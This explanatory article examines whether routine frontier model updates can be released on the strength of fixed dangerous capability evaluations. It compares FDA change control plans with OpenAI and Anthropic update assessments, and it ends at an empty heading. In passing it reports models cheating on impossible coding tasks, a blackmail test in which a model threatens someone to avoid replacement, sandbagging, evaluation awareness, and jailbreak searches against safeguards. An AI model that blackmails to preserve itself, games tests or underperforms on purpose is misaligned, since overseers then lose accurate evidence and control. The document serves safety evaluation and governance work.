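# Dangerous capability evaluations as a release test for routine frontier model updates

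## What a release gate for model updates is

Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, keep changing them after release. Suppose a developer trains a released model further so that it makes fewer mistakes in spreadsheets. The team reruns the dangerous capability tests it used on the original, and the scores hardly change. The developer must then decide whether these results are enough to release the new version or whether it must first repeat the full risk assessment, with outside experts and human trials.

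A *release gate* is a rule, set in advance, that lets an *update* ship if it meets stated criteria on a *fixed suite*. An update is any changed version of a released model, whether or not it has a new version number. A fixed suite is a set of evaluations and scoring rules that the developer chose before building the update. The alternative is a *full reassessment*, in which the developer completely redoes the threat scenarios, the in-depth evaluations, the safeguards and the release decision. Developers ship updates far more often than they can do full reassessments, so a gate would save most of the work. It would also require most of the judgements to be made before anyone has seen the update.

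### How developers make an update

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its *weights*, which training adjusts. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, which gives it most of its knowledge. In post-training, the developer turns that knowledge into useful behaviour by training the model to imitate good answers, by training it to favour answers that people prefer, or by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success.

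In the lightest kind of update, the developer starts from the released weights and does more post-training. Distillation is a larger change, in which the developer trains another model, usually a smaller and cheaper one, to reproduce the original's outputs. The developer may sell the new model under the same product name even though all its weights are different. An update can also start from a *checkpoint*, a copy of the weights saved at some point in training. The developer resumes pre-training from it on more or newer documents and then redoes the post-training, which comes close to building a new model.

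A small amount of retraining can change a model's answers well outside the subject it was meant to affect. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, measured where a model's answers change when it is trained for a narrow purpose. Before each training run, they declared the region of questions in which answers were supposed to change, such as medicine. They then compared the old and new models, mainly on multiple-choice questions from eleven subject areas. For updates aimed at one subject or one policy, only about 7–36% of the changed answers fell inside the declared region. One medical update changed 9.9% of the answers outside medicine, although accuracy there rose by only 1.1 percentage points. The models were small by frontier standards (1.5 to 72 billion weights) and the study was not about dangerous abilities, so it doesn't show that narrow training increases them. It does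 weaken the case for inferring an update's effects from its purpose.

### Dangerous capability evaluations

A *dangerous capability evaluation* tests whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares twelve companies' policies and finds that the most common concerns are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Three forms of test are common, and each can be illustrated with a harmless example.

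In a question set, the model answers written questions and testers count the correct answers. One question might describe a laboratory reaction that produced nothing and ask which of four mistakes explains the failure. In an agent task, the model gets a goal and tools, such as a command line, and a program checks whether the model reached the goal. Testers might set up a practice web server with a deliberate security hole and ask the model to fetch a short code hidden on it. A human trial, or uplift study, measures how much the model improves people's performance. Organisers might randomly split novices into two groups, give only one group access to the model, and ask everyone to grow a culture of baker's yeast. The uplift is the difference between the groups' success rates.

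These forms of testing differ in how long they take and what they can show. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, explains that automated question sets run quickly but often give an incomplete view of what a model can do. Human trials and expert red teaming, in which specialists try to get harmful help from the model, take longer but give evidence that applies better to the real world. A gate that must run for every update will tend to rely on automated tests.

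The result of any evaluation depends on *elicitation*, meaning the prompting, tools, computing time and fine-tuning that testers use to bring out what a model can do. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between what they measured and what the model could do with better elicitation. Evaluations can also become less informative over time. An evaluation is *saturated* when models score so near the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. It is *stale* when its result no longer means what it did, because questions leaked, threats changed or methods improved. Even a good test of ability will miss a *behavioural regression*, a worsening in how a model behaves from one version to the next. For example, an update may be no better than its predecessor at writing malicious code but agree to write it more often.

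### Thresholds and the full reassessment

Scores mean little until someone relates them to a *capability threshold*, the level of dangerous ability at which a developer's framework requires stronger safeguards. Developers mostly define these thresholds in words. In the version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that METR quotes, a model reaches the "High" level for biology and chemistry when it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, meaning help beyond what the tools of 2021 already offered. The definition doesn't include a test score. Most of the other policies also define their thresholds in words, but METR names xAI and Magic as the two that rely heavily on numerical benchmarks.

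So a developer needs an argument connecting scores to the threshold, and the Frontier Model Forum describes three ways to make one. A *bottleneck assessment* tests the skill that experts believe keeps an attacker from causing serious harm. If that skill is laboratory technique, the developer tests whether novices can carry out laboratory protocols with the model's help. In a *threat simulation assessment*, people work through a long stretch of a scenario with and without the model, so the developer doesn't have to assume which skill is the obstacle. A *relative capability assessment* compares the new model with one the developer has already assessed. The developer can show either that the new model is broadly weaker than a model judged safe without safeguards, or that it performs about as well as a model judged safe with specific safeguards and will ship with similar ones. A release gate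 is essentially a relative capability assessment with the criteria fixed beforehand.

The rest of a full reassessment consists mostly of work other than testing. Developers first work with outside specialists to model how a model could contribute to severe harm, and choose evaluations to fit those threats. After the evaluations, they set safeguards and decide whether to release the model. METR found nine common elements in the policies, most of which concern matters that capability evaluations cannot settle: protecting the weights from theft, restricting what the deployed model will do, the conditions for halting deployment or development, oversight, and revision of the policy itself. All twelve policies cover deployment safeguards, and nine contain conditions for halting deployment.

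The thresholds also change. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to developers' safety frameworks, reproduces the changelog of Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework. In March 2026 Anthropic revised its risk tiers in all four categories of systemic risk. In June it revised the thresholds for automated AI research and for new chemical or biological weapons, and in July it revised the automated research threshold again. If a suite was written to fit the February wording on automated research, the standard it was meant to test could have changed three times by August while its questions stayed the same.

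### The predetermined change control plan

The idea is modelled on medical device regulation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises devices before sale, and a manufacturer must normally file a new submission for any later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This rule fits badly with software that improves by retraining. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve *predetermined change control plans*, which give a manufacturer advance approval for specified future changes to a product, provided each change passes the tests set out in the plan.

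In the guidance now in force, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), FDA asks for a description of the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) stresses that the manufacturer must implement each change exactly as the plan prescribes, and that a deviation or an out-of-scope change still requires a new submission. The December 2024 edition explains the three parts in detail and gives a hypothetical example of an intensive care monitor that reads signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable.

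The *description of modifications* lists the changes the manufacturer plans to make. In the example, the manufacturer wants to retrain the monitor's model on more data to reduce false alarms. The agency recommends a limited number of specific, testable changes, and the device must stay within its intended use.

The *modification protocol* sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and roll out the change. It contains the *acceptance criteria*, each of which is the score or comparison that a changed version must meet to pass one evaluation. The monitor has two criteria. The false-alarm rate must fall significantly, and sensitivity, the share of real emergencies that the monitor detects, must stay within a fixed margin of the original device's. The manufacturer has to keep the test data away from the people who develop the model. It compares each new version with both the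 previous version and the original, which stops a series of small losses from adding up unnoticed. If a change misses its criteria, the manufacturer records the failure and does not implement the change. It may test again only if an analysis traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan.

The *impact assessment* sets out the benefits and risks of each individual change, how the changes affect one another, and their cumulative effect. It must also explain why the tests in the protocol would still assure safety.

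Manufacturers have been slow to take up the offer. Researchers found that only 43 (5.4%) of 794 AI-enabled devices the agency authorised from 2023 to 2025 had such a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, a report from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory affairs.

### What a plan for a frontier model would have to specify

The description of modifications would list the permitted training methods, the kinds of data, a ceiling on computing power, and the *reference model*, the fully assessed earlier model with which the developer compares each update. It would also list what falls outside the plan, such as new tools or new types of input. In Usama and Qadir's stricter version, the developer declares the region of intended change before training and publishes a digital fingerprint of the declaration, so that nobody can later redraw the region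 to fit the results. Updates made with ordinary training rarely passed their test. Updates did much better when the developer also trained the model to keep its old answers on unrelated prompts. A few hundred to a few thousand samples were then often enough to certify that at most 5% of answers outside the region had changed.

That guarantee covers multiple-choice and similar decisions. No update qualified for it in open-ended chat, where noise alone had a large effect. When Usama and Qadir grouped the requests to an unchanged model differently, 11–21% of its responses changed in substance. Agent tasks and conversations with experts are also open-ended, so a declared scope could support the dangerous capability evaluations in a gate but could hardly replace them.

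The protocol would contain the fixed suite, the elicitation that testers must apply to both models, and an acceptance criterion for each evaluation. It would set a *safety margin*, the distance between the pass mark and the level thought dangerous, to allow for error. It could adapt the FDA's double comparison by comparing each update with both the reference model and the latest release. It could also borrow the FDA's rule on retesting, because without one a team under deadline could rerun the suite until the update passed.

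The impact assessment is the hardest part. It would have to explain why a dangerous change in the model would show up in these particular scores, and state which events, such as a revised threshold, end the permission. Someone would also have to approve it. A device manufacturer submits its plan to a regulator that can refuse it, whereas a developer that writes its own gate also decides whether to approve it, unless the law says otherwise. The European Union's AI Act has a related exemption for changes that a provider specified in its initial conformity assessment.

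### Showing that a model cannot do something

Later in the FDA's monitor example, the manufacturer retrains the software again and notices that it can now predict instability before onset, an ability that the earlier version lacked and that was not in the plan. The FDA requires a new submission if the manufacturer wants to claim the new ability. But a release gate for a frontier model is meant to catch unplanned abilities whether or not the developer advertises them, because users can find them either way.

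A device test has to show that the product still works, while a release gate has to show that the model still cannot do something. Written as formulas, the two look like mirror images. Let *s* be the monitor's sensitivity, *d* a model's score on a dangerous task, and *m* the tolerated difference:

- device: *s*(new) ≥ *s*(original) − *m*
- release gate: *d*(update) ≤ *d*(reference) + *m*

The two tests are no longer symmetrical when the testers do poor work. If they use bad sensor data for the monitor and clumsy prompts for the model, both scores come out too low. The monitor then fails, which gives its manufacturer a strong reason to find out why, but the model passes, so its developer can release it and has less reason to investigate. A success proves that a model can do a task, while repeated failures prove only that it couldn't do the task with the prompts, tools and computing time it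 was given. Developers know this, and METR found that seven of the twelve policies state an intention to bring out a model's full capabilities.

A manufacturer can test a monitor on patients who resemble the ones it will serve, and those patients do not look for readings that confuse it. Some people, however, search for ways to misuse a model, and they need only one that works.

Comparing an update with a fully assessed reference model makes the evaluators' task easier, because they only have to show that the update is no more dangerous than the reference, rather than prove from scratch that it is harmless. Some elicitation errors will also cancel out if they lower both models' scores equally. But the errors can differ between the models, for example when further post-training makes the update better at using tools that the old prompts never gave it. The suite will then miss the improvement.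 If the assessors of the reference model overlooked an ability, every later comparison will use a flawed baseline.

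## How one routine update was assessed: OpenAI's August 2026 release

OpenAI relied on a comparison of this kind when it updated its GPT-5.6 models in August 2026. It had released GPT-5.6 on 9 July as a family of three models, with Sol as the flagship and Luna as the fastest and cheapest. Four weeks later, it released new versions of Sol and Luna in ChatGPT. ChatGPT Work and the coding tool Codex stayed on the July versions.

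Developers usually release a model with a *system card*, a document that describes the model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the August versions, devotes about half of its 28 pages to dangerous capabilities in three categories, which are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a "High" model as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and a "Critical" model as one that could open new routes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had rated the July models High in the first two categories and below High in self-improvement. The August versions received the same ratings and safeguards.

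OpenAI doesn't explain how it changed the models. It describes their training only through a general account of data sources, so an outsider can't tell whether the update was light post-training or something closer to a new model. The table lists what supported the ratings.

| Category and level | What OpenAI ran | What it skipped or did not report | What it inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, High | Four tests; both models exceeded the threshold on three | Nothing | Both models are still High |
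| Biology, Critical | Protein binding (Sol 5.27%, threshold 30%) and DNA design (Sol 12.55%, threshold 90%) | A test on viral shells; scores for Luna | Neither model is Critical |
| Cyber, High | Hacking challenges, web attacks and a simulated network, all on near-final checkpoints | Six web challenges; two retired network scenarios | The launch models match the checkpoints and are still High |
| Cyber, Critical | The High-level tests above | A result for VulnLMP, the test listed for this level | Neither model is Critical, because both resemble their July versions |
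| AI self-improvement, High | No tests in this category | The whole category | Both models are below High, because Sol's general scores resemble July's |

### Biology

OpenAI believes that a novice's main obstacle is laboratory skill, so its four High-level tests measure whether models can work out why experiments failed or supply knowledge that people normally learn through laboratory work. It based the thresholds on the performance of human experts. For 350 virology questions, for example, the threshold was 31%, roughly the score of a virologist at the 80th percentile. Both models exceeded that threshold, as well as those for 156 questions about unpublished laboratory procedures and a 60-question multiple-choice test, where OpenAI cautiously counted every refusal as a correct answer. They fell short only on 108 questions about published procedures, where the better model, Sol, scored 44.14%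 against a threshold of 54%.

None of this was likely to affect the release, because the July models already had High-level safeguards and high scores only confirmed that those should stay. The Critical-level tests mattered more because a Critical result could have required stronger protection.

In the protein test, the model must identify which one of five candidate proteins binds to a target. All five were designed to attach to the same spot, and the model can use a computer and a browser. Sol scored 5.27%, down from 7.6% in July. In the DNA test, the model designs sequences that should bind strongly to proteins that control gene activity, and OpenAI counts how often they beat designs from Ledidi, a free program. Sol's designs won 12.55% of the time, down from 13.7%. OpenAI based the thresholds of 30% and 90% on a survey of 20 outside experts and the judgement of its own specialists.

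These gaps are wide. The protein score rose by 7.2 percentage points between GPT-5.5 and the July version of Sol, and it would take more than three further rises of that size to reach 30%.

OpenAI skipped the third Critical-level test, in which a model predicts how well altered shells of AAV, a small virus, will package their contents. It cited a *majority rule*, under which a model counts as Critical only if it exceeds the thresholds on most of the tests. The model had already scored below the thresholds on the other two tests, so the third result could not change the rating.

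But the July version of Sol had come closest to its threshold on this test, scoring 0.529 against a threshold of 0.600. That is 88% of the threshold, compared with 25% for protein binding and 15% for DNA design. The tests use different measures, so these percentages are only roughly comparable. Still, a modest improvement could have put the model over this threshold, the only one OpenAI didn't check.

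The arithmetic behind the decision is correct, but the majority rule makes the doubtful assumption that a model able to help create a new biological threat would do well on most of these tests. If one of the abilities is enough to remove an expert's main obstacle, a single high score should matter. Under the rule, a model could exceed the threshold on viral shells and remain below Critical. If the other two tests came back low first, the team would never learn about the high score, and this could happen at every later update.

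A release gate could avoid this by running the test nearest its threshold first and treating any single crossing as a reason to investigate. In August there was no particular sign of a jump, since both scores OpenAI measured had fallen.

Leaving out Luna's Critical-level scores also relies on the assumption that the smaller model is weaker wherever it matters. That is usually a reasonable guess, and Luna did worse than Sol on the cyber tests. But Luna scored higher than Sol on the 60-question biology test, at 82.97%, so Sol isn't guaranteed to be the stronger model in every area.

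### Cybersecurity

OpenAI ran its cyber tests on near-final checkpoints, not on the models it shipped. It justified this by stating that it added no "net-new training designed to advance cyber capabilities" between the checkpoints and the launch models. Testing a checkpoint lets evaluators start before the model is finished.

The justification holds only if training for other purposes doesn't affect hacking ability, which Usama and Qadir's results give some reason to doubt. More directly, training that makes a model better at ordinary programming, using tools or persisting with long tasks could also make it better at attacking computers. The words "net-new" also leave room for more of the cyber training that was already under way. OpenAI doesn't state how much training separated the checkpoints from the launch models. Since these tests are automated, it could have repeated at least some of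 them on the final weights.

The tests themselves varied in how much they could reveal:

- For the hacking challenges, which are hidden-code tasks on practice systems, OpenAI had chosen 63 that an earlier model, GPT-5.3 Codex, rarely solved. Sol now scored 97.06%, which confirms the High rating but saturates the test.
- CVE-Bench asks the model to find and exploit flaws in web applications without seeing their source code. OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 challenges because of technical trouble, which is harmless only if the other six are not unusual. Sol was above the High threshold and Luna below it.
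- The *cyber range* is a simulated network in which the model must plan and complete a whole attack. The model passes a scenario if it succeeds in any of 16 attempts. Sol passed 10 of 12 scenarios, with no result for a thirteenth, and Luna passed 8 of 13. The older GPT-5.5 had passed 12 of 13.

OpenAI retired two range scenarios for this release because models passed them so reliably and other scenarios covered the same skills. But an easy scenario can still be useful as a check on the test setup. If a strong model suddenly fails it, a broken tool or a refusal is a likely explanation, and testers should then distrust the model's failures on harder scenarios too. Retiring scenarios also changes the overall pass rate, even if the model stays the same. If OpenAI had kept both scenarios and Sol had passed them, its rate would have been 85.7% instead of 83.3%.

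For the Critical level, OpenAI lists VulnLMP, a test of whether models can find and exploit flaws in widely used real software, but it gives no result for August. It rated Sol and Luna below Critical because their measured abilities were similar to those of the July versions, which were also below Critical. This is a relative capability assessment, but OpenAI doesn't define how close the results must be to count as similar. Its published range results also leave out the July models, so readers can compare the August version of Sol with GPT-5.5 on the range but not with the July version used as its reference.

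### AI self-improvement

OpenAI did not test whether the updated models could speed up AI research. It reasoned that Sol performed much like the July version on "several intelligence evaluations", and that Sol had already been below High. It doesn't name those evaluations or give their scores.

This inference holds only if general scores rise whenever the ability to do AI research rises. That is plausible when two versions are nearly identical and both are far from the threshold. But a model trained on long programming projects might get much better at running experiments while its scores on general questions hardly changed. The inference is also weaker if the reference model was close to the threshold, and the August card doesn't give the distance.

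OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, again includes tests for the High level of self-improvement. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes its finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released externally at that level. GPT-6.2 Sol remained below it. OpenAI's best released model therefore crossed the threshold within fifteen weeks of the update for which the company skipped the tests, which shows how short-lived a judgement of "below High" can be. The result doesn't show that OpenAI misjudged Sol in August, because Astra is a more powerful model from a later generation.

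### The safeguards

OpenAI also carried over most of its evidence about safeguards. Before the July release, it had spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's refusals across many requests. It had also used expert and outside testers. One tester, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, reported in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that Sol refused 66% of high-risk biological prompts and correctly answered 99% of safe ones.

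OpenAI reports its own tests of the models' refusals for the August release but names no new outside biology test. Sol gave acceptable responses to 95.4% of the most severe biological prompts, compared with 94.3% in July. The card refers readers to the July results for how well the monitoring systems around the model performed.

That reference is valid only if the monitors work equally well on the new weights. This is more likely for a filter that reads only the finished text than for one that reads the model's internal signals. In July, OpenAI had added *activation classifiers* to Sol, which read those signals while the model generates an answer and can stop the generation. Further training can alter the internal patterns that such a classifier learned to recognise, so a developer would need to retest the classifier after an update even if every capability score stayed the same. The August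 version also did significantly worse on a self-harm test, which capability scores would not have shown.

### The October 2026 update

OpenAI soon repeated the arrangement with its next generation. It launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna in September 2026, and *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* describes their training as similar to that of the more powerful GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI documented the two models in an appendix to Astra's system card, dated 22 September (OpenAI, 2026), rather than in a separate card. The card for an update to both models, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (OpenAI, 2026), followed on 7 October.

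The two documents came out 15 days apart, compared with 28 days between the July and August cards. The new versions again went to ChatGPT, while the models behind Work and Codex stayed the same, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users, Adds New 'Intelligent UI'*. The newspaper reports that ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, so a routine update can reach a very large number of people within days.

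The set of tests had also grown. Unlike the August card, the October card has a chapter on alignment (whether a model acts as its developer and users intend), with tests on obeying restrictions, respecting warnings and not deceiving users. New tests are welcome, but they have no earlier scores to serve as a baseline. When OpenAI revised some of its alignment evaluations in September, it dealt with this problem by publishing Astra's results on the new versions. A gate would need the same practice for its capability tests, with the developer rerunning the reference model whenever the suite changes.

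### Claude Opus 4.1

Anthropic began from a different question in August 2025, when it updated Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.1. It asked first whether the update needed a comprehensive assessment at all. Its policy required one only if a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) gives two ways to meet that standard:

- Automated tests in risky fields show a gain worth at least four times the *effective compute*, which is computing power adjusted for better training methods.
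- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other methods of drawing out the model's abilities have accumulated.

Anthropic judged that Opus 4.1 met neither, so its policy required no further testing. It voluntarily ran automated tests but left out human trials, expert red teaming, new tests by government partners, many saturated evaluations, one of its two AI research suites and a survey of how its staff used the model. For outside evidence, it relied on assessments of Opus 4 from three months earlier. In *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement*, thezvi accepted the principle that a very small version change should not trigger an entire round of tests.

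Most scores barely changed. Opus 4.1 solved 18 of 35 hacking challenges, up from 16 for Opus 4, and scored 0.48 on creative biology, up from 0.47. On a set of 42 hard programming problems, it solved 18.4 on average, up from 16.6. The threshold was half the set, or 21 problems, so two more updates with the same gain would have crossed it, although each would have looked incremental compared with the last. The six-month criterion and a comparison with the original model both limit this kind of drift.

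The programming score rose while several AI research scores fell. On one task, which was to make a piece of code run faster, the model's best speed-up dropped from about 73 times to 58. Anthropic attributed the lower scores to normal fluctuation, which may well be right. But the results are some reason to be cautious about OpenAI's later inference from general scores to research ability, because they show that scores on even related tests don't always rise and fall together.

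Anthropic took some of the same shortcuts as OpenAI. It ran its blackmail test on versions "extremely similar, but not identical" to the released ones. In that test, a model in a fictional company can avoid being replaced only by threatening someone. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic tested all three areas of dangerous capability, including autonomous AI research, and had a published rule for when a full round of tests was due.

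The update also exposed mistakes in the original assessment. One test measured how often a model cheated on impossible programming tasks after being told not to. Anthropic had published a rate of 5% for Opus 4, but the correct figure was 19%. Opus 4.1 cheated 18% of the time, about as often as Opus 4, but it would have seemed more than three times worse compared with the published figure. Anthropic also found that it had misreported two of the five criteria in a test of whether models can get around the screening of DNA orders. A published score that was too high would be more dangerous for a gate, because it could hide a real increase. If a gate compares an update with figures from an old card, any errors in those figures will affect the result, so the developer should test both models again under the same conditions.

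By 2026, Anthropic was using a different comparison for at least one incremental release. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model, even though Opus 4.8 did somewhat better than its own predecessor on most cyber tests. Under this comparison, an update can improve considerably and still rely on an earlier assessment. But the comparison supports release only to the extent that the two models have similar safeguards and users. If the stronger model was safe because few people could use it, its safety is little evidence that a weaker model is safe for anyone to use.

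## Deciding which updates can rely on an earlier assessment

OpenAI's August release and Claude Opus 4.1 relied on the same kind of argument. An earlier model was safe enough to release and the new one is much like it, so the new one is safe enough too. Written out in full, this argument has five premises:

1. The reference model's risk was acceptable, given its safeguards and its users.
2. The update differs from the reference model in ways the developer knows.
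3. The fixed suite would detect any difference in dangerous capability that matters.
4. The safeguards still work on the new version.
5. Nothing outside the model has changed the risk since the assessment.

If all five are true and the update passes the suite, its risk should be acceptable. If any of them is false, the update may still be harmless, but passing the suite is no longer a good reason to think so.

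A developer has to be very confident in each premise to be fairly confident in all of them. If their doubts about the five premises are independent, a developer who is 95% confident in each should be only 77% confident in all five (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). To be 95% confident in all five, they would need to be about 99% confident in each. In practice the doubts overlap, which raises the combined figure somewhat. For example, a developer who keeps poor records of what changed in training will also struggle to choose tests that would catch the change.

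### The evidence for each premise

The evidence that the reference model was safe enough is its full assessment, including the scores, the elicitation and the reasoning, because the final rating alone is too coarse. Two models can both be rated High in biology even if one barely reaches that level and the other is just short of Critical. The scores must also be right, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have published wrong ones. In September 2026, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's published results on HealthBench, a test of health advice, because it had misconfigured the evaluation.

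To know how an update differs from the model assessed earlier, the developer needs a record of the starting weights, the training data and methods, the computing power and any new tools. That record isn't enough by itself. Usama and Qadir found that most of the answers changed by narrow training lay outside the intended region, so the developer also has to look for changes in areas the training wasn't supposed to affect.

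The premise that the suite would detect an increase in dangerous capabilities needs evidence about the suite as well as the model. Developers could, for example, train a copy of the reference model to be better at a dangerous task and check whether its scores on the suite rise. The Frontier Model Forum recommends comparing models at similar stages of development and confirming that low scores reflect a lack of ability rather than refusals or *sandbagging* (deliberate underperformance by the model).

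Sandbagging is a particular problem for comparisons between versions, because one may recognise tests more readily than the other. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra, according to the system card that thezvi quotes. That doesn't prove that GPT-6.2 Astra held anything back. But if one version performs worse when it recognises a test and the other doesn't, the two could get the same score without being equally capable.

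A developer can test an update's safeguards by replaying old attacks on the new version. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes such regression testing, in which the company checks that its defences still stop every jailbreak from earlier rounds. Replaying attacks can't reveal weaknesses specific to the new weights, so OpenAI also started a new round of red teaming. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The next release, the GPT-6.2 models, lost some of this resistance, and OpenAI had to adjust which high-risk requests they refuse.

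The last premise can fail even if the model doesn't change. The Frontier Model Forum notes that people often find better prompts and tools soon after a release, so users may be able to access abilities months later that were out of reach at launch. It suggests allowing room for this or treating results as valid for a limited time. Attackers can also combine models, using one for ideas and another for practical details, so a competitor's release can raise the risk from an unchanged model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) likewise points out that new methods of attack can require new safeguards even when capabilities stay constant. A developer therefore needs a dated review of the threats, even if it also tests the update.

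Anthropic already writes some of its reasoning in this form. The misalignment chapter of its *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight numbered claims. One supporting claim is that experience with earlier models makes severe, undetected misalignment unlikely in the models the report covers. Anthropic also lists what could undermine the argument, including sudden changes as models grow. This format lets a critic dispute a particular step and ask what follows if it fails.

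### What triggers a new assessment

Developers need a rule for when the comparison is no longer good enough. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set the unusually specific fourfold and six-month limits that applied to Opus 4.1. It also let the company's Responsible Scaling Officer order a comprehensive assessment at any time.

The fourfold rule applied to the total increase since the last comprehensive assessment, so three updates that each multiplied effective compute by 1.6 would together have exceeded the limit (1.6³ ≈ 4.1). The measurement was inexact because someone had to estimate how much extra computing power a rise in test scores was worth. The six-month rule was cruder but easier to apply.

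Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, made periodic Risk Reports central to the policy and set rules for their timing, contents and external review. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, kept that structure. A single report can cover many models. The misalignment chapter of the August report focuses on Claude Mythos 5 and an unnamed "Model 2", and covers Anthropic's other models in about a page.

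Under the old rule, Anthropic asked how much the model had improved since the last comprehensive assessment. With Risk Reports, the natural question is whether the argument in the latest report still covers the updated model. That suits a company that releases updates often, since one careful argument can support many releases, but it also leaves more to judgement. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls flexibility the policy's fundamental design principle. Anthropic presents the new policy as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Both descriptions can be accurate, because publishing the reasons for a decision doesn't limit what the company may decide.

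Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for a further assessment when a later version of a model has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". This wording sensibly covers both new skills and better scores on existing ones, but it sets no numerical threshold, so two careful people could disagree about whether the same five-point gain was material.

Stelling and colleagues criticise this kind of language across the industry. They scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. They found that vague commitments made it hard to predict what a company would do or check afterwards whether it had kept its word. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because its thresholds used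 words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

The words "meaningful" and "material" also set no fixed limit, so an outsider who thinks DeepMind should have reassessed an update can't point to one that the company crossed. DeepMind could reply that a fixed number goes out of date and invites developers to stop just short of it. That is a fair defence of using judgement, but DeepMind could answer much of the criticism by publishing its reasons for each decision. The study appeared in December 2025, before Anthropic's third version, so its scores don't cover the Risk Reports.

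OpenAI's 2025 framework applies to any new or updated release with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold that existing safeguards don't address. A small improvement just below a threshold can therefore matter more than a large one in a model that is already rated High but is still far from Critical. The weakness is that the developer must already have a good idea of how close the model is to the next threshold.

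On 18 August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, much of the framework dates from 2023, and OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing its thresholds. OpenAI still used the framework's High and Critical levels for GPT-6.2 in November.

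The day after that release, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a safety review that a model must pass before it advances to each stage, from research to internal use to public release. It also introduced *safety cases*, structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. A developer can apply a trigger based on stages without measuring anything, because it knows when a model is about to advance. But the trigger doesn't determine how thorough the review of a small update has to be.

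### Testing whether to test

Most of these rules are circular, because a developer needs to know whether an update is much more capable before it can decide whether to measure the update's capabilities. Developers usually get around this by running quick general benchmarks on every version and reserving the more demanding dangerous capability evaluations for versions whose scores rise sharply.

The Frontier Model Forum says these benchmarks should test basic abilities, such as mathematical reasoning and scientific understanding, that tend to improve together with specialised ones. The benchmarks must not be saturated, and their results shouldn't depend on how a question is phrased. Developers may begin with part of a benchmark and run the rest only if the first scores approach a level of concern.

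Some developers also use *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *pᵢ* to the *i*-th of *N* pieces of text that actually follow, then:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*)

A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. Perplexity takes little compute to measure and changes smoothly, so developers can follow it during training, before ordinary benchmarks become informative.

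On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed perplexity, combined with other evaluations, as a shared measure for limits on AI capabilities. The Greek outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

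A developer comparing two versions of its own model can largely avoid the first problem. The second is worse for a release gate, because routine updates often consist of post-training, which is where models learn much of their reasoning and tool use. Perplexity could help detect the effects of more pre-training but still miss a version that has become much better at long tasks.

General benchmark scores correlate with dangerous capabilities largely because the models being compared differ in many ways at once, including size and training data, and bigger models tend to be better at nearly everything. The correlation may not hold for an update that changes only one part of a model's training.

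The Frontier Model Forum warns that models can perform similarly on general tests while improving in a narrow, risky area, and suggests that experts look for such cases. Some abilities need separate attention even when general scores are low. For example, a new type of input that lets a model help with laboratory work might call for a thorough assessment, while a longer memory might not.

Quick tests reduce the work of deciding whether an update needs a full assessment, but they don't fully remove the circularity of testing a model to decide whether it needs testing. Facts the developer already knows without testing can help more. These are how long it has been since the last full assessment, how much computing power the update used, what data it added, and whether the model has new tools or users. Limits on these can trigger a reassessment whatever the benchmarks show.

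### GPT-6.2 and the meaning of a version number

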